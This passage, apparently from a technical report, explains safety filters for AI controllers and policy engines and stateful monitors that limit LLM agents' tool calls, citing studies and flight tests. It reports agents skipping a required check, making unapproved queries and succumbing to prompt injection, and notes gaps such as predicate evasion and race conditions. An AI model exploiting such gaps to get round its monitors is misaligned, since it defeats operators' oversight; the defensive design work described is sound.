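If the AI is already braking at 2 m/s², the filter passes its command through unchanged. If the AI isn't braking, the filter brakes at only 1.5 m/s². At this distance, a switch would not yet intervene.

The filter first acts when h equals v/α, which leaves the car 1/α seconds of travel before it would need full braking. The table shows this for a car at a steady 15 m/s.

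| Filter | Distance from the wall when it first acts |
|---|---|
| Ideal switch | 18.75 m |
| Switch set to allow for a half-second delay | 26.25 m |
| Barrier filter, α = 2 | 26.25 m |
| Barrier filter, α = 1 | 33.75 m |
| Barrier filter, α = 0.5 | 48.75 m |

A small α makes the filter brake gently but early, while a large one makes it act more like a switch. If α is 1 and the AI never brakes, the filter's braking rises smoothly from zero to about 4.9 m/s², then eases off as the car approaches the wall more and more slowly. The calculation assumes that the brakes respond immediately. A delay would require extra margin here too.

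Most machines have several controls, so the filter must choose among many safe combinations. It picks the one closest to the AI's command by minimising the squared difference between them. For many machines, the barrier condition is a linear inequality in the controls, so the minimisation is a quadratic program, which computers solve quickly.

Finding a valid h is the hard part. The distance d alone does not work, for example, because braking changes the speed immediately but the distance only later. The current rate of change of d is therefore the same whether the brakes are on or off, so the inequality does not constrain braking. A valid h must also leave at least one command available in every safe state. If the filter's formula required braking at 9 m/s² in a car that can brake at no more than 6 m/s², the quadratic program would have no solution. Hobbs and colleagues recommend keeping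 a fallback for that case.

The method works well when h is easy to find. The Robotarium, a laboratory at the Georgia Institute of Technology, lets people anywhere send code to drive a group of small robots. The operators can't check every program for collisions, so they treat each one as a black box and pass its commands through a barrier filter. The robots are simple enough that the operators could calculate the safe set in advance.

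### Computing the safe set

Engineers derived the car's safe set with basic physics, but few machines have such a simple formula. For other machines, reachability analysis can compute the set. It starts from the failure states, such as all positions inside an obstacle, and works backwards in time to find every state from which the machine can't avoid failing. The safe set consists of all the remaining states.

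The most general version, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, treats the problem as a game. The controller picks the commands that keep the machine as far from failure as possible, while an opponent picks the worst disturbances, such as wind, within stated bounds. Each state has a value, V, which is the closest the machine would come to failure if both sides played perfectly. The state is safe if V is above zero. For the car with no disturbances, V is the gap left after full braking, so the method gives the same formula for h. It also gives the best escape command in every state, which designers can use as a fallback.

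Calculating V can take a lot of computation because software usually does it at every point of a grid, and the number of points multiplies with each quantity in the state. *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* (Borquez, 2026) used a grid of 101 × 281 × 181 points, or about 5.1 million, for a small wheeled robot whose state is just two position coordinates and a heading. A model with eight quantities and 100 values for each would need 10¹⁶ points.

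Neural networks can approximate V without a grid. In *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle*, Dallas, Lew and colleagues (2026) trained one for a racing car with eight state variables, so that a filter could keep a human driver on the track. Few random states lie close to the edge of the safe set, where accuracy matters most, so the researchers added trajectories that only just stay on the track to the training data. They calculated these by starting at the moment when the car grazes the edge of the track and running the equations of motion backwards. The network then learned faster and failures fell, and the filter ran in about 3 milliseconds.

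Using a network gains this speed but loses the guarantee, because the network can be wrong about a state that nobody has checked. With such a filter, engineers again have to trust a learned component.

### Simulating an escape

A predictive filter avoids computing the whole safe set by checking only the state that the machine is about to enter. Ten times a second, for instance, it can do the following:

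1. Predict where the AI's command would put the machine a tenth of a second from now.
2. Simulate the fallback manoeuvre from there.
3. Check that the simulated path breaks no limit and ends in a state where the machine can remain safely for as long as necessary.
4. Let the command through if the path passes, and start the fallback if it doesn't.

The first step takes the car from 30 metres to 28.5 metres from the wall. Full braking from there takes 2.5 seconds and leaves 9.75 metres to spare, so the AI keeps control. The checks keep passing until the car is 19.5 metres away. One more step would take it to 18 metres, which is too close to stop, so the brakes come on at 19.5 and the car stops 0.75 metres from the wall.

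The third step matters because a simulation covers a limited time, so it has to end in a state that the vehicle can safely maintain. A car can stop, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving, so designers use a circle that it can keep flying. For a spacecraft, they might use a safe orbit. Auto GCAS, the F-16's ground-collision avoidance system, similarly simulates its pull-up and acts when the predicted path comes within a buffer of the terrain.

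This method works for complicated machines because simulating one path takes far less computation than working out a whole set. Engineers can also easily update the simulation when the machine or its surroundings change. But the method needs an accurate model. Errors accumulate along the simulated path, so the prediction becomes less reliable the longer the escape takes. Designers can shorten the simulation by calculating a larger set of safe end states beforehand.

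Other predictive filters search for a new plan at every step instead of relying on a fixed manoeuvre. *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (Jun and Joa, 2026) describes one for a simulated parking car. It looks one or two seconds ahead and finds a collision-free path close to the one the AI proposed. With the two-second horizon, this took about 80 of the 100 milliseconds available per step on a fast desktop computer. Having a plan at one step doesn't guarantee that one will exist at the next. Requiring each plan to end in a state proven to be safe would provide that guarantee, but Jun and Joa leave this for future work.

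### Filters during training

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error, with rewards for good results. On a real machine, the errors can destroy the machine. Developers can subtract reward for dangerous behaviour, but Hobbs and colleagues point out that the right penalty is hard to choose, can distort performance, and does not guarantee safety once the controller is in use. The alternative, which researchers call shielding, is to place a safety filter between the learner and the machine. The learner can still try any command, and the filter blocks the dangerous ones before they reach the motors.

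Researchers have not yet settled how best to combine a shield with training. One difficulty is that a shield hides the consequences of bad commands from the learner, so a car whose shield always brakes for it may never learn to brake. Developers can penalise the learner whenever the shield intervenes, but they need to leave the shield in place unless they have separate evidence that the finished controller is safe without it.

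### Flight tests on a modified F-16

The most demanding public test of barrier functions so far took place on the X-62A VISTA, an F-16 the US Air Force modified to try out new flight software. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports five flights from Edwards Air Force Base in September 2024. The researchers know of no earlier use of barrier functions on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft. The lead author runs 3Laws, a company that sells such technology.

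Their filter, Guardrails, simulates a fallback manoeuvre, a level turn through 180 degrees, and calculates how close the aircraft would come to any limit along the way. This gives a value of h for the aircraft's present state. Instead of solving for the nearest safe command, Guardrails then blends two commands:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × fallback's command, where λ = e^(−βh)

Here β is a positive number that the designers choose. Far from every limit, λ is almost zero and the pilot flies normally. At the edge of the safe set, λ is 1 and the fallback has full control. For the car at 30 metres, a β of 0.1 per metre would make λ about 0.32 and the braking about 1.9 m/s². The team chose blending because an ordinary barrier filter requires calculating how h changes with every part of the aircraft's state, which is slow to do by simulation for a model with eight quantities.

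To enforce several limits at once, Guardrails uses the limit with the smallest h. A level turn suits this approach because it takes the aircraft away from forbidden airspace without changing its altitude.

A human pilot tried to break the limits. In one test, Guardrails had to keep the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet while the pilot tried to climb through the ceiling and then dive through the floor. In another, the pilot flew at a geofence, an invisible vertical boundary, then tried for about 25 seconds to roll the aircraft across it. The last tests combined a geofence, an altitude floor and an acceleration limit of 4 g, four times that of gravity. During one of these, which lasted ten minutes, the pilot repeatedly tried to break through.

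Guardrails completed all 14 test points and kept the aircraft within every altitude limit and geofence. Acceleration sometimes exceeded its limit by a fraction of a g, because Guardrails only capped the command and the aircraft's response overshot what the simplified model predicted. The team suggests adding margin or using a better model. Guardrails also intervened fairly far above the altitude floor, and when the pilot kept pushing down, the aircraft bobbed gently as control shifted between the pilot and Guardrails. More aggressive blending would have reduced the bobbing, but the team wanted the pilot to keep some control near the limits.

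These flights are good evidence that a simple model can support a useful filter on a fast, complicated aircraft, but they are much weaker evidence about AI pilots, because none flew. The proof allows any command from any pilot, but it applies only to the model, and the flights compared the model with the real aircraft only in manoeuvres that human pilots chose. An AI pilot might change its commands faster than a human can, or learn to fly in conditions where the model is poor. Loss of airspeed may be one such condition, because the model left out changes in speed, no limit covered loss of airspeed, and the aircraft slowed rapidly in some of the tests. A fair test would use an AI pilot that had trained against the filter, with a reward for breaking the limits.

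### Known weaknesses and the usual remedies

A filter's model of the machine can be wrong. Suppose the road is wet and the example car can brake at only 4 m/s². A switch set at 18.75 metres would let the car hit the wall at about 8.7 m/s. The barrier filter with α at 1 would also fail, but it starts braking earlier, so the car would hit the wall at about 4 m/s.

The usual remedy is to design for the worst case. If the designers assume 4 m/s² on every road, the switch acts at about 28 metres instead of 18.75, which is safe on wet roads and needlessly early on dry ones. Hobbs and colleagues describe a general method in which designers state bounds on all disturbances, such as wind, and require the barrier condition to hold for every disturbance within them. The guarantee holds only within those bounds. When the bounds form a box or another shape with flat sides, the filter only has to check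 the corners.

Engineers handle sensor error the same way if they know how large it can be. If the distance reading could be 2 metres too long and the speed reading 0.5 m/s too low, the filter should assume 28 metres and 15.5 m/s. That reduces h from 11.25 to about 8 metres. The method fails for sensors whose errors have no known bound. A neural network that processes camera images can miss the wall altogether, and a filter that relies on it will then calculate a large safety margin from the wrong distance.

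Late activation is a problem even with perfect sensors and a perfect model. Mathematical guarantees often assume that the filter checks continuously, but real filters check at intervals, and the machine can leave the safe set between two checks. Borquez measured the effect with the small wheeled robot, which had to cross a walled area with four obstacles while the filter updated its command every 0.1 to 0.4 seconds. The robot's controller ignored obstacles, so only the filter could prevent collisions. A filter that switched at the edge of the safe set kept only 5 to 11 of every 100 runs free of collisions.

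Borquez's remedy is to switch one step earlier, at any state from which the worst possible command and disturbance could take the robot out of the safe set before the next check. If the example car could accelerate at 3 m/s² and its filter ran ten times a second, it would switch at about 21 metres instead of 18.75. In the robot simulations, switching earlier raised the number of safe runs to between 67 and 86 out of 100.

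That is a large improvement but not a guarantee. Borquez attributes the remaining collisions to the safe set, which still assumes continuous control. The collisions typically overlapped an obstacle by only 6 to 16 millimetres, less than the grid's 20-millimetre spacing, so the coarse grid may account for some of them. In either case, the fix is a margin a few centimetres wide.

These margins shrink a safe set that is often already too small. Methods that produce a formula for a complicated machine's safe set tend to leave out many states that are really safe, and so does a fallback with only one manoeuvre. At 15 metres from the wall and 15 m/s, the example car can't stop in time, but it might be able to steer away. Adding manoeuvres enlarges the safe set, but each one has to be verified. Auto ACAS, a related system that prevents collisions between aircraft, evaluates nine.

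A filter can also keep the machine safe but prevent it from finishing its task. Jun and Joa tested this in their parking simulation. The AI proposed four routes, each to a different parking space, and in half of the 100 scenarios a wall blocked the ones it preferred. With a standard filter that stayed close to the AI's preferred route, the vehicle never hit anything, but in those 50 scenarios it stopped near the wall and never parked. Jun and Joa's own filter considers all four routes together and can switch to another when the preferred one is blocked. With that filter, the vehicle also avoided collisions and parked in 98 or 99 of the 100 scenarios, depending on how far ahead the filter looked.

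Engineers call such a standstill an unwanted equilibrium or a deadlock. The machine can also get stuck in a cycle in which the AI pushes towards the limit and the filter pushes back, as when the F-16 bobbed. A safety filter alone cannot rule out either problem, because finishing the task is a liveness property. The planner has to detect that the filter has overridden it and look for another way to finish the task.

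A more serious problem is that a filter may protect one quantity while letting another become unsafe. *When are safety filters safe?* (Choi, Tomlin and colleagues, 2025) shows that a barrier filter can keep its own limit while other parts of the machine's state grow without bound, even if they would have stayed under control without the filter. This could happen with a two-wheeled balancing robot, which has to drive forward to stay upright when it leans forward. A filter that only enforces a distance from a wall would stop the wheels, and the robot would fall over. Choi and colleagues give mathematical conditions under which the rest of the state stays bounded, and advise designers to check them before using a barrier function. Designers can also add limits for the other quantities, as the VISTA team proposes to do with the aircraft's pitch and its angle to the airflow.

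### The aviation standard

ASTM F3269-21, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), turns the Simplex idea into a published aviation standard. It is mainly for drones of all sizes, though parts of it may apply to crewed aircraft. It gives manufacturers a way to use software they couldn't certify by the usual methods, such as a neural network or a component from the car industry whose source code they can't obtain. One of its worked examples is a machine-learning autopilot. The standard is also meant to let manufacturers update the untrusted software after certification with as little new approval work as possible.

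The standard divides the filter into an input manager that checks incoming data, a safety monitor that looks for misbehaviour, a switch that changes controllers, and a recovery function that serves as the fallback. All four must meet the assurance level that the untrusted function would otherwise have needed. For example, if an autopilot failure could be catastrophic, the filter needs the most rigorous level of checking, but the autopilot no longer does. Nagarajan and colleagues, who include members of the group that wrote the second edition, explained the reasoning behind it while it was still a draft.

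They also describe a test of coverage. Designers list all the conditions in which the untrusted function is meant to operate, such as its range of speeds. Each condition needs a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a fallback that can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, the designers must build it or forbid the aircraft to operate in that condition. The filter therefore limits the operational design domain, which can be no larger than the region in which the fallback works.

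To address the camera problem, the draft also bars the filter from directly using data from an unverified source. The input manager has to check such data for consistency first. For example, if a neural network estimates the distance to an obstacle, the designers might compare its estimate with radar before the monitor relies on it.

The standard covers architecture but leaves the manufacturer to work out how to compute a safe set and choose α. Complying with it doesn't show that the fallback's model is right. A filter also adds parts that can fail and software that someone can attack. Hobbs and colleagues therefore advise against using one when a simple controller, which engineers can test or verify completely, would be enough.

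### How much carries over to software agents

For the refund agent, the two sets are usually the same. Blocking a payment leaves the total refunded unchanged, so the agent needs no extra margin to stop before the limit.

Actions that continue by themselves are the exception. Suppose a customer paid $120 and has received $60 back, and the agent has scheduled two more credits of $40 each. The total refunded is within the limit today but will reach $140. Unless someone can still cancel a credit, the account is in the constraint set but outside the safe set, like the car 15 metres from the wall. The monitor should therefore count payments when the agent schedules them. The same applies to queued emails and programs that the agent has left running.

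The mathematics of barrier functions is much harder to transfer. The filter could brake the car by the right amount because distance and speed change smoothly and predictably. No equation of motion describes a customer's messages, and there is often no slightly safer version of a tool call such as deleting a file. For most of a software agent's actions, the monitor can only allow or block the action, and someone has to write the rule it applies.

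## Writing rules for an agent's individual tool calls

An LLM calls a tool by writing a short structured request that contains the tool's name and a value for each argument, such as an order number and an amount. The program around the model then runs the tool. Because the request is structured, a policy engine can compare a few named values with written rules and ignore the conversation and the model's reasoning.

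### How a policy engine decides

AWS's *Policy Overview* follows one request through AgentCore, the company's service for running agents. The agent wants to refund $450 on order 12345.

1. A gateway, which is a server between the agent and its tools, intercepts the request before it reaches the refund tool.
2. The gateway extracts the tool's name, the order number and the amount. It takes the user's identity from a token that the login system issued.
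3. The policy engine compares these values with its rules. One rule permits this user to make refunds under $500, so it matches.
4. If other rules also match and disagree, the engine applies a fixed order of precedence.
5. The gateway passes the request to the refund tool or refuses it.
6. The engine logs the decision.

Some values in the second step are more reliable than others. AWS points out that the model can't alter the token, but it writes the arguments and may get them wrong. A rule that keeps refunds under $500 therefore can't establish that $450 is the right amount.

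*Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (Ge, 2026) recommends logging every call's arguments, result, time and calling agent in a store where entries can be added but not changed. Ge examined the source code of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer, and found that it kept its logs in an ordinary folder where a compromised agent could delete them. Logging is also useful before a rule takes effect. AWS's engine has a log-only mode that records which calls the rules would have blocked, without blocking them.

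### Default deny and conflicting rules

Cedar, the AWS policy language, has permit rules and forbid rules. According to Cedar's documentation, the engine allows a request if at least one permit rule matches it and no forbid rule does. It denies all other requests, including those that match no rule. The order of the rules makes no difference.

A default-deny policy blocks any action that no rule permits, which protects against actions the rule writers didn't think of. If a developer connects a gift-card tool to the refund agent and writes no rule for it, the agent can't use it. Under the opposite default, the agent could issue gift cards until somebody noticed.

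Google Cloud's *Authorization policy overview*, however, describes an evaluation order in which a request is allowed if it matches no deny rule and there are no allow rules. Deleting the last allow rule in such a system opens access instead of closing it.

Giving forbid rules precedence makes them easier to understand, because a forbid rule holds whatever permissions anyone adds later. But a forbid rule can also block more than its author intended. In an example from AWS, one rule permits refunds under $100 for gold customers, and another forbids refunds under $500 for gold and platinum customers, so the permission never has any effect.

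An engine must also handle rules that fail to run, for instance because they read a field that doesn't exist. Cedar skips the faulty rule. Its designers considered denying the request instead, but then one faulty rule could have stopped an application that was working well with a hundred other rules. Skipping a permit rule is safe because default deny still applies, but skipping a forbid rule can allow the action it was meant to block.

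Process plants usually wire emergency shutdowns so that a broken wire or a power failure shuts the plant down. A company that likewise wants an error in checking its refund limits to block the refund can write the essential conditions into permit rules, or have its application refuse any request for which Cedar reports an error. AgentCore also prevents many of these errors by checking each rule against a description of the tools and their arguments before accepting it.

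### Rules for the refund agent

The refund agent may refund only orders that belong to the customer it is serving, may pay at most $200 per refund, and may not use any other payment tool. In pseudocode, its rules are:

```
allow  read_order(order)
       when the order belongs to the logged-in customer

allow  issue_refund(order, amount)
       when the order belongs to the logged-in customer
       and  amount is more than $0
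       and  amount is at most $200

forbid every payment tool except issue_refund
```

Suppose a customer named Maya has logged in. Order 5012 is hers, and order 7301 belongs to someone else.

| Tool call | Forbid rule | Allow rules | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| issue_refund(5012, $120) | Doesn't match | The refund rule matches | Allow |
| issue_refund(7301, $45) | Doesn't match | None matches, because the order isn't Maya's | Deny by default |
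| send_money("Maya", $120) | Matches | Make no difference | Deny |

The engine would refuse send_money even without the forbid rule, because no rule allows it. The forbid rule keeps send_money blocked if the other rules change later, for example if a manager lets the agent use every tool during the holiday rush. The lower bound on the refund amount matters because a refund of −$50 is also "at most $200", and a carelessly written payment tool might respond by charging the customer.

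The ownership condition works only if the engine gets the order's owner from a reliable source. If the model supplied the owner's name as an argument, it could make any order appear to be Maya's, so the engine should use the company's order records instead. Cedar supports this by letting an application give the engine data about users and resources, such as who owns a photo. AgentCore is more restrictive. According to AWS, the only context available to a rule there is the tool's arguments, although a rule can also read the login token. A rule can therefore check the order number, 7301, but not who owns the order, so the company would have to build the ownership check into the refund tool.

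### Where the check can sit

Developers can put the check inside the agent's own software, at a gateway, or in the operating system.

| Position | What it can check | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Agent framework | Every tool call, including calls to built-in tools, and the user's task | What a program does after a tool has started it |
| Gateway | The tool, arguments and user for every call that passes through | Built-in tools and direct network connections |
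| Operating-system sandbox | Files, network connections and running programs | What an action means, such as how much money it moves |

An agent framework is the code that repeatedly calls the model, runs a tool and returns the result. A check in the framework has access to the most information, but it often runs in the same program as the agent, so code that the agent executes might be able to alter it.

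A gateway is separate from the agent, and security staff can review the gateway's rules in one place instead of searching the code of many tools. AWS's gateway also hides from the model any tool that the rules would always deny.

A sandbox restricts what a running program can reach. This matters because, as Ableidinger (2026) explains in *Constraining AI agents with Red Hat AI*, an agent on a laptop typically inherits everything its user can access, often including files, the network and the credentials in memory. Ge favours isolation by the operating system because it doesn't depend on how the agent processes language, so a cleverly worded message can't change it. But a sandbox can't distinguish a $20 refund from a $20,000 one if both are encrypted messages to the same payment server.

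The positions work best together. If the sandbox allows network connections only to the gateway, a program can't bypass the gateway, which can then check the amounts. Ge's prototype used a lightweight sandbox, and everything except an additional check by a language model added only about 18 milliseconds. OpenClaw could also run in a sandbox, but this was off by default. Its limits on behaviour were in a text file that became part of the model's prompt.

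Microsoft notes that general policy engines have no model of how an agent runs, so developers who use one still have to decide when to call it, what information to send it and how to enforce its decisions.

### AgentSpec

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a rule language designed specifically for agents. Each rule has a trigger, a check and an enforcement action. The trigger is an event, such as the agent being about to transfer money. The check is a set of true-or-false tests, called predicates, such as whether the recipient is outside the user's family. If every predicate is true, the system carries out the enforcement action, which can be to stop the agent, ask the user, run a preset action or have the model reconsider.

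The software intercepts the agent before each action, after each result and when the agent finishes. It allows any action that no rule covers, so the people who write the rules have to foresee each danger.

The researchers tested hand-written rules on three kinds of agent.

| Agent | Test | Rules | Result with the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes and runs Python programs | 750 risky instructions | 25 | Flagged 333 of the 422 programs the agent tried to run |
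| Controls a household robot | 250 hazardous tasks | 12 | Completed none of the hazardous tasks |
| Drives a car | 8 situations that had led to traffic violations or a stuck car | 6 | Passed every run |

Wang and colleagues report that their rules stopped over 90% of the Python agent's unsafe programs, although 333 out of 422 is 79%. The proportion rises to 91% without two categories in which, on inspection, the agent's programs didn't contain the flaw it had been told to write. The rules flagged only 3 of 25 programs in the side-channel category, which covers indirect leaks of information, for example through timing. The researchers also reviewed the flagged programs as a user would, and let 58 run because they were harmless.

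Without rules, the robot completed as many as 79% of the hazardous tasks in one category, breaking and dropping things. One rule, which lets the robot pour liquid only onto objects listed as allowed to get wet, covered 96 of the 250 tasks. Success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%.

These results show that short rules can describe a wide range of dangers. They are weaker evidence that such rules would catch unfamiliar dangers, because the researchers wrote the Python rules from the test set's descriptions of the risks. Checking the predicates was fast enough to be practical, taking 1 to 3 milliseconds, while the agents' runs lasted 10 to 25 seconds on average.

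### Progent

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) starts from the opposite default and applies the principle of least privilege, which means giving a program only the permissions its task requires. Each rule names one tool, allows or forbids calls to it, and sets conditions on the arguments. A condition can compare numbers, check whether a value is in a list or match a text pattern.

When the agent makes a call, Progent collects the rules for that tool and checks the forbid rules first. The first rule whose conditions hold decides the outcome, and if none holds, Progent blocks the call. It then normally sends the agent the reason and a reminder of the user's task, so the agent can carry on.

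Shi and colleagues tested Progent against prompt injection with GPT-4o as the agent. Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, which Palumbo and colleagues also used, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on Agent Security Bench, which has ten kinds of agent and five attack templates. Agents completed about as many harmless tasks as they did without Progent. A language model wrote the rules for each task, and the researchers automatically approved its proposals to loosen them during the task, to simulate a careless user.

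The AgentDojo figures aren't directly comparable with those of Palumbo and colleagues, whose prompt already included a mild defence. Attacks succeed less often against newer models even without Progent. With Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 6.8% to 0.5%.

Most of the remaining failures on Agent Security Bench involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. When the researchers wrote the rules by hand, knowing which tools to trust, no attacks succeeded. A simpler defence, which chose the tools for each task but set no conditions on their arguments, let more attacks through and prevented more useful work. It had to either remove a payment tool or allow payments to anyone.

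Progent can run inside the agent's software or as a proxy, a relay between the agent and its model and tools. The proxy requires no changes to the agent's code but misses tools built into the agent. Either way, Progent can't stop an attack that uses only permitted actions. The researchers left out two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel, because a rule that permits hotel bookings permits that booking too. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that the guarantee depends on correct and complete rules, which are easy to get wrong when written by hand.

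### Proving properties of a rule set

Software can find some of these mistakes before the rules go into use. Because Cedar has no loops or memory, a tool can translate a set of rules into a mathematical formula describing every request the rules allow. A solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a formula, can then look for a counterexample.

To check the $200 cap, for instance, an engineer can have the solver search for a refund request over $200 that the rules allow. If one exists, the solver produces it. If not, the cap holds for every possible request, including ones nobody would have thought to test.

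Torlak (2026), in *SymCert*, describes five checks that an AWS service uses:

- whether a rule set denies every request
- whether it allows every request
- whether one rule set allows everything that another allows
- whether two rule sets allow exactly the same requests
- whether two rule sets have no allowed request in common

Torlak also used the proof checker Lean to prove that the checks never miss a violation or report a false one, as long as the solver is correct. A demonstration tool built on these checks examined eight sample applications published by Cedar's developers. It found possible mistakes, such as redundant rules, in three of them, and a typical query took less than 40 milliseconds to solve.

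AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* shows how comparing two versions of a policy can reveal an error that is hard to see. In a photo-sharing application, one rule lets people view photos they own and any image that isn't private. A developer splits it into three shorter rules: owners may view their own photos, anyone may view image files, and nobody may view private files. The comparison shows that the new version is stricter. Owners can no longer view their own private photos, because the third rule overrides the first.

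The same comparison would reveal the difference between "under $200" and "at most $200", but a person would still have to decide which the company wants. The proof covers only the rules, so it can't show that the refund tool pays the right customer or that $200 is a sensible cap.

### Designing tools that rules can limit

A tool's arguments determine how much a rule can control. In `send_money(recipient, amount)`, a rule can require the recipient to be on an approved list and the amount to be at most $200. A narrower tool leaves less to check. The refund agent's `issue_refund(order, amount)` has no recipient argument. If it always refunds the card used for the order, a hidden instruction can't redirect the money to an attacker.

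Suppose instead that the agent has `run_python(program)`, and the program can reach the payment system. The only argument is a program, so applying the rule requires predicting what that program will do.

The Python rules in AgentSpec show how hard it is to write accurate rules. One is meant to stop programs from spreading material from untrusted websites. Its predicates test whether the program requests a page outside an approved list and whether it prints or writes anything. The rule correctly flags a short program that downloads such a page and prints it, but it would also flag one that downloads the page and prints only the word "finished". Wang and colleagues say that tracing how data moves through the program would make the rule more accurate.

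Programs can also get past such tests. A predicate that looks for the delete command "rm" will miss a program that deletes files with a different function or assembles the command from separate letters as it runs. Better predicates would catch more of these cases but not all, because no algorithm can determine, for every possible program, whether it will ever perform a given action.

Checking the program's effects while it runs is more reliable. A sandbox can block file and network access when the program attempts it. The program can make payments only by calling issue_refund through the gateway, so the policy engine can check the order number and amount.

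Agents that operate a computer by clicking on the screen pose a similar problem, and Progent doesn't cover them. A rule can easily bound the two numbers in a call such as click(640, 310), but what the click does depends on what is on the screen at the time. Shi and colleagues suggest confining clicks to a permitted application's region of the screen. This would keep the agent out of other applications, but it wouldn't distinguish the "Cancel" button from the "Pay" button in the same window.

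Someone has to build and maintain each narrow tool, while an agent that can write programs can handle tasks for which nobody has built a tool. Narrow tools are usually worth the work for moving money, where a company can list the few operations it needs.

### Ten refunds of $200

Even well-designed tools and correct rules for individual calls can allow a harmful series of calls. Suppose Maya returns a coat that cost $200. The agent calls issue_refund for the full price, and the policy engine allows it. If the agent makes the same call nine more times, the engine allows those too, because each call is for Maya's own order, uses the permitted tool and stays within the cap. The company ends up paying $2,000 in refunds for a $200 coat.

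A rule that caps each refund at the price of the order wouldn't stop an agent from refunding the same order ten times, because each refund equals the price. To block the second refund, the policy engine needs a record of the first. Cedar rules don't store earlier requests, so another component has to keep the running total of refunds and supply it with each new request.

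## Tracking state so that limits can depend on history

A stateless rule depends only on the current call. To block the second refund on Maya's coat, the company needs a stateful rule, which also depends on earlier calls and their results. The record that a stateful rule uses is called the state model.

Calls of different kinds can combine in the same way. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a company database and then emails someone outside the company. Each step is routine, but together they may leak company data.

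Sometimes an agent causes harm by skipping a step. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that finds moving objects in dashcam video. The agent first estimates how the camera moved, then uses the estimate to separate moving objects from the background. The rules require it to check the estimate before using it. In a recorded run, the agent skipped that check, and the final output still passed its format test.

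### Rules as automata

The simplest state model is a finite automaton. It has a fixed list of states, a starting state, and transitions between states, each triggered by a particular kind of step. A monitor tracks the current state and, when the agent proposes a call, looks for a matching transition from that state. If it finds one, it allows the call and the automaton moves to the next state. Otherwise, the monitor blocks the call.

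For example, the rule "read an order before refunding it" needs two states per order, unread and read. The transition for issue_refund starts only from the "read" state, so the monitor blocks any refund on an unread order.

Schneider used machines of this kind, called security automata, to prove that blocking can enforce only safety properties. They can enforce "read before refunding" but not "close every file you open", which is a liveness property.

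An automaton can also track a running total. It could have a separate state for every amount from $0.00 to $500.00, which would take 50,001 states. In practice, programmers store the amount in a variable and have the transitions test it.

### State for the refund agent

The company now adds three conditions to Maya's refunds. The agent must have read the order, refunds on an order can't exceed its price, and no customer can receive more than $500 a day.

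```
state  orders_read               cleared after each conversation
       refunded[order]           kept permanently
       refunded_today[customer]  total for the last 24 hours

allow  issue_refund(order, amount)
       when the order belongs to the logged-in customer
       and  amount is more than $0 and at most $200
       and  order is in orders_read
       and  refunded[order] + amount is at most the price paid
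       and  refunded_today[customer] + amount is at most $500
```

Suppose Maya has three orders, 5020, 5021 and 5022, each for one item costing $200.

| Proposed refund | State when the agent proposes it | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| $200 on 5020 | No orders read, $0 refunded today | Deny: the agent has not read the order |
| $200 on 5020 | 5020 read, $0 refunded today | Allow |
| $200 on 5020 again | 5020 read, $200 refunded today | Deny: refunds would exceed the price |
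| $200 on 5021 | 5020 and 5021 read, $200 refunded today | Allow |
| $200 on 5022 | All three read, $400 refunded today | Deny: the day's total would be $600 |

The last refund is for a real order at the right price, and only the running total reveals the problem.

Each part of the state needs its own lifetime. If the daily total disappeared at the end of a conversation, Maya could start a new one and receive another $500. Permissions, by contrast, often need to expire when a session ends. Palumbo and colleagues tested a group of agents that research the side effects of medicines. An agent had to get a supervisor's approval before querying US drug labels, and an approval from one session did not carry over to the next. Without a monitor, the agents made 40 unapproved queries in 15 trials. With one, they made none and still answered correctly every time.

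Designers also have to choose when the monitor updates its state. *Sapien*, the Google monitor for general-purpose agents, has one function that checks a proposed call without changing the state and another that updates the state after the call returns, so denied and unfinished calls don't affect it. This design works well for an agent that makes one call at a time.

### Two refunds at the same time

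Suppose Maya has received $200 today and opens two chat windows. In each, a separate copy of the agent requests $200 for a different order.

| Step | First request | Second request | Recorded total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The monitor reads the total | | $200 |
| 2 | | The monitor reads the total | $200 |
| 3 | $200 + $200 = $400, so it allows the refund | | $200 |
| 4 | | $200 + $200 = $400, so it allows the refund | $200 |
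| 5 | The payment goes through | | $400 |
| 6 | | The payment goes through | $600 |

Both decisions were correct according to the record, but Maya has received $100 more than the limit. Programmers call this a race condition. It can happen by accident, and anyone who discovers it can exploit it by sending many requests at once.

The remedy is to reserve the money before paying it. The monitor checks the total and adds the new amount in a single operation that no other request can interrupt. The first request raises the total to $400. The second would raise it to $600, which is over the limit, so the monitor rejects it.

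If the payment system rejects a payment, the monitor releases the reservation. If the payment system doesn't respond, the monitor has to keep the reservation until the payment's outcome is known, because the money may have gone out. A reservation left unresolved can block a legitimate refund until someone clears it.

Reservations work only if every copy of the monitor uses the same up-to-date total, so a spending limit needs strict consistency. Kaptein and Khan work at Kyvvu, which develops a policy engine whose shared record is "eventually consistent", meaning that an update may take a moment to reach every part of the system. According to Kaptein and colleagues, the engine may therefore miss violations when many agents run at once. They consider this acceptable for most rules but suggest strict consistency for the most sensitive ones, although it makes the agents wait for one another.

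### A short summary of the path

An agent may take thousands of steps, and rereading them all before each new one would be slow. Kaptein and colleagues propose instead keeping a compact state vector, a list of facts that the engine updates after every step. It might contain the highest sensitivity level of any data the agent has read, whether a person has approved the task, and the number of steps so far. The engine can apply rules that depend only on these facts as accurately as if it had reread the full history. For example, a rule that requires approval before any outside email needs only the second fact.

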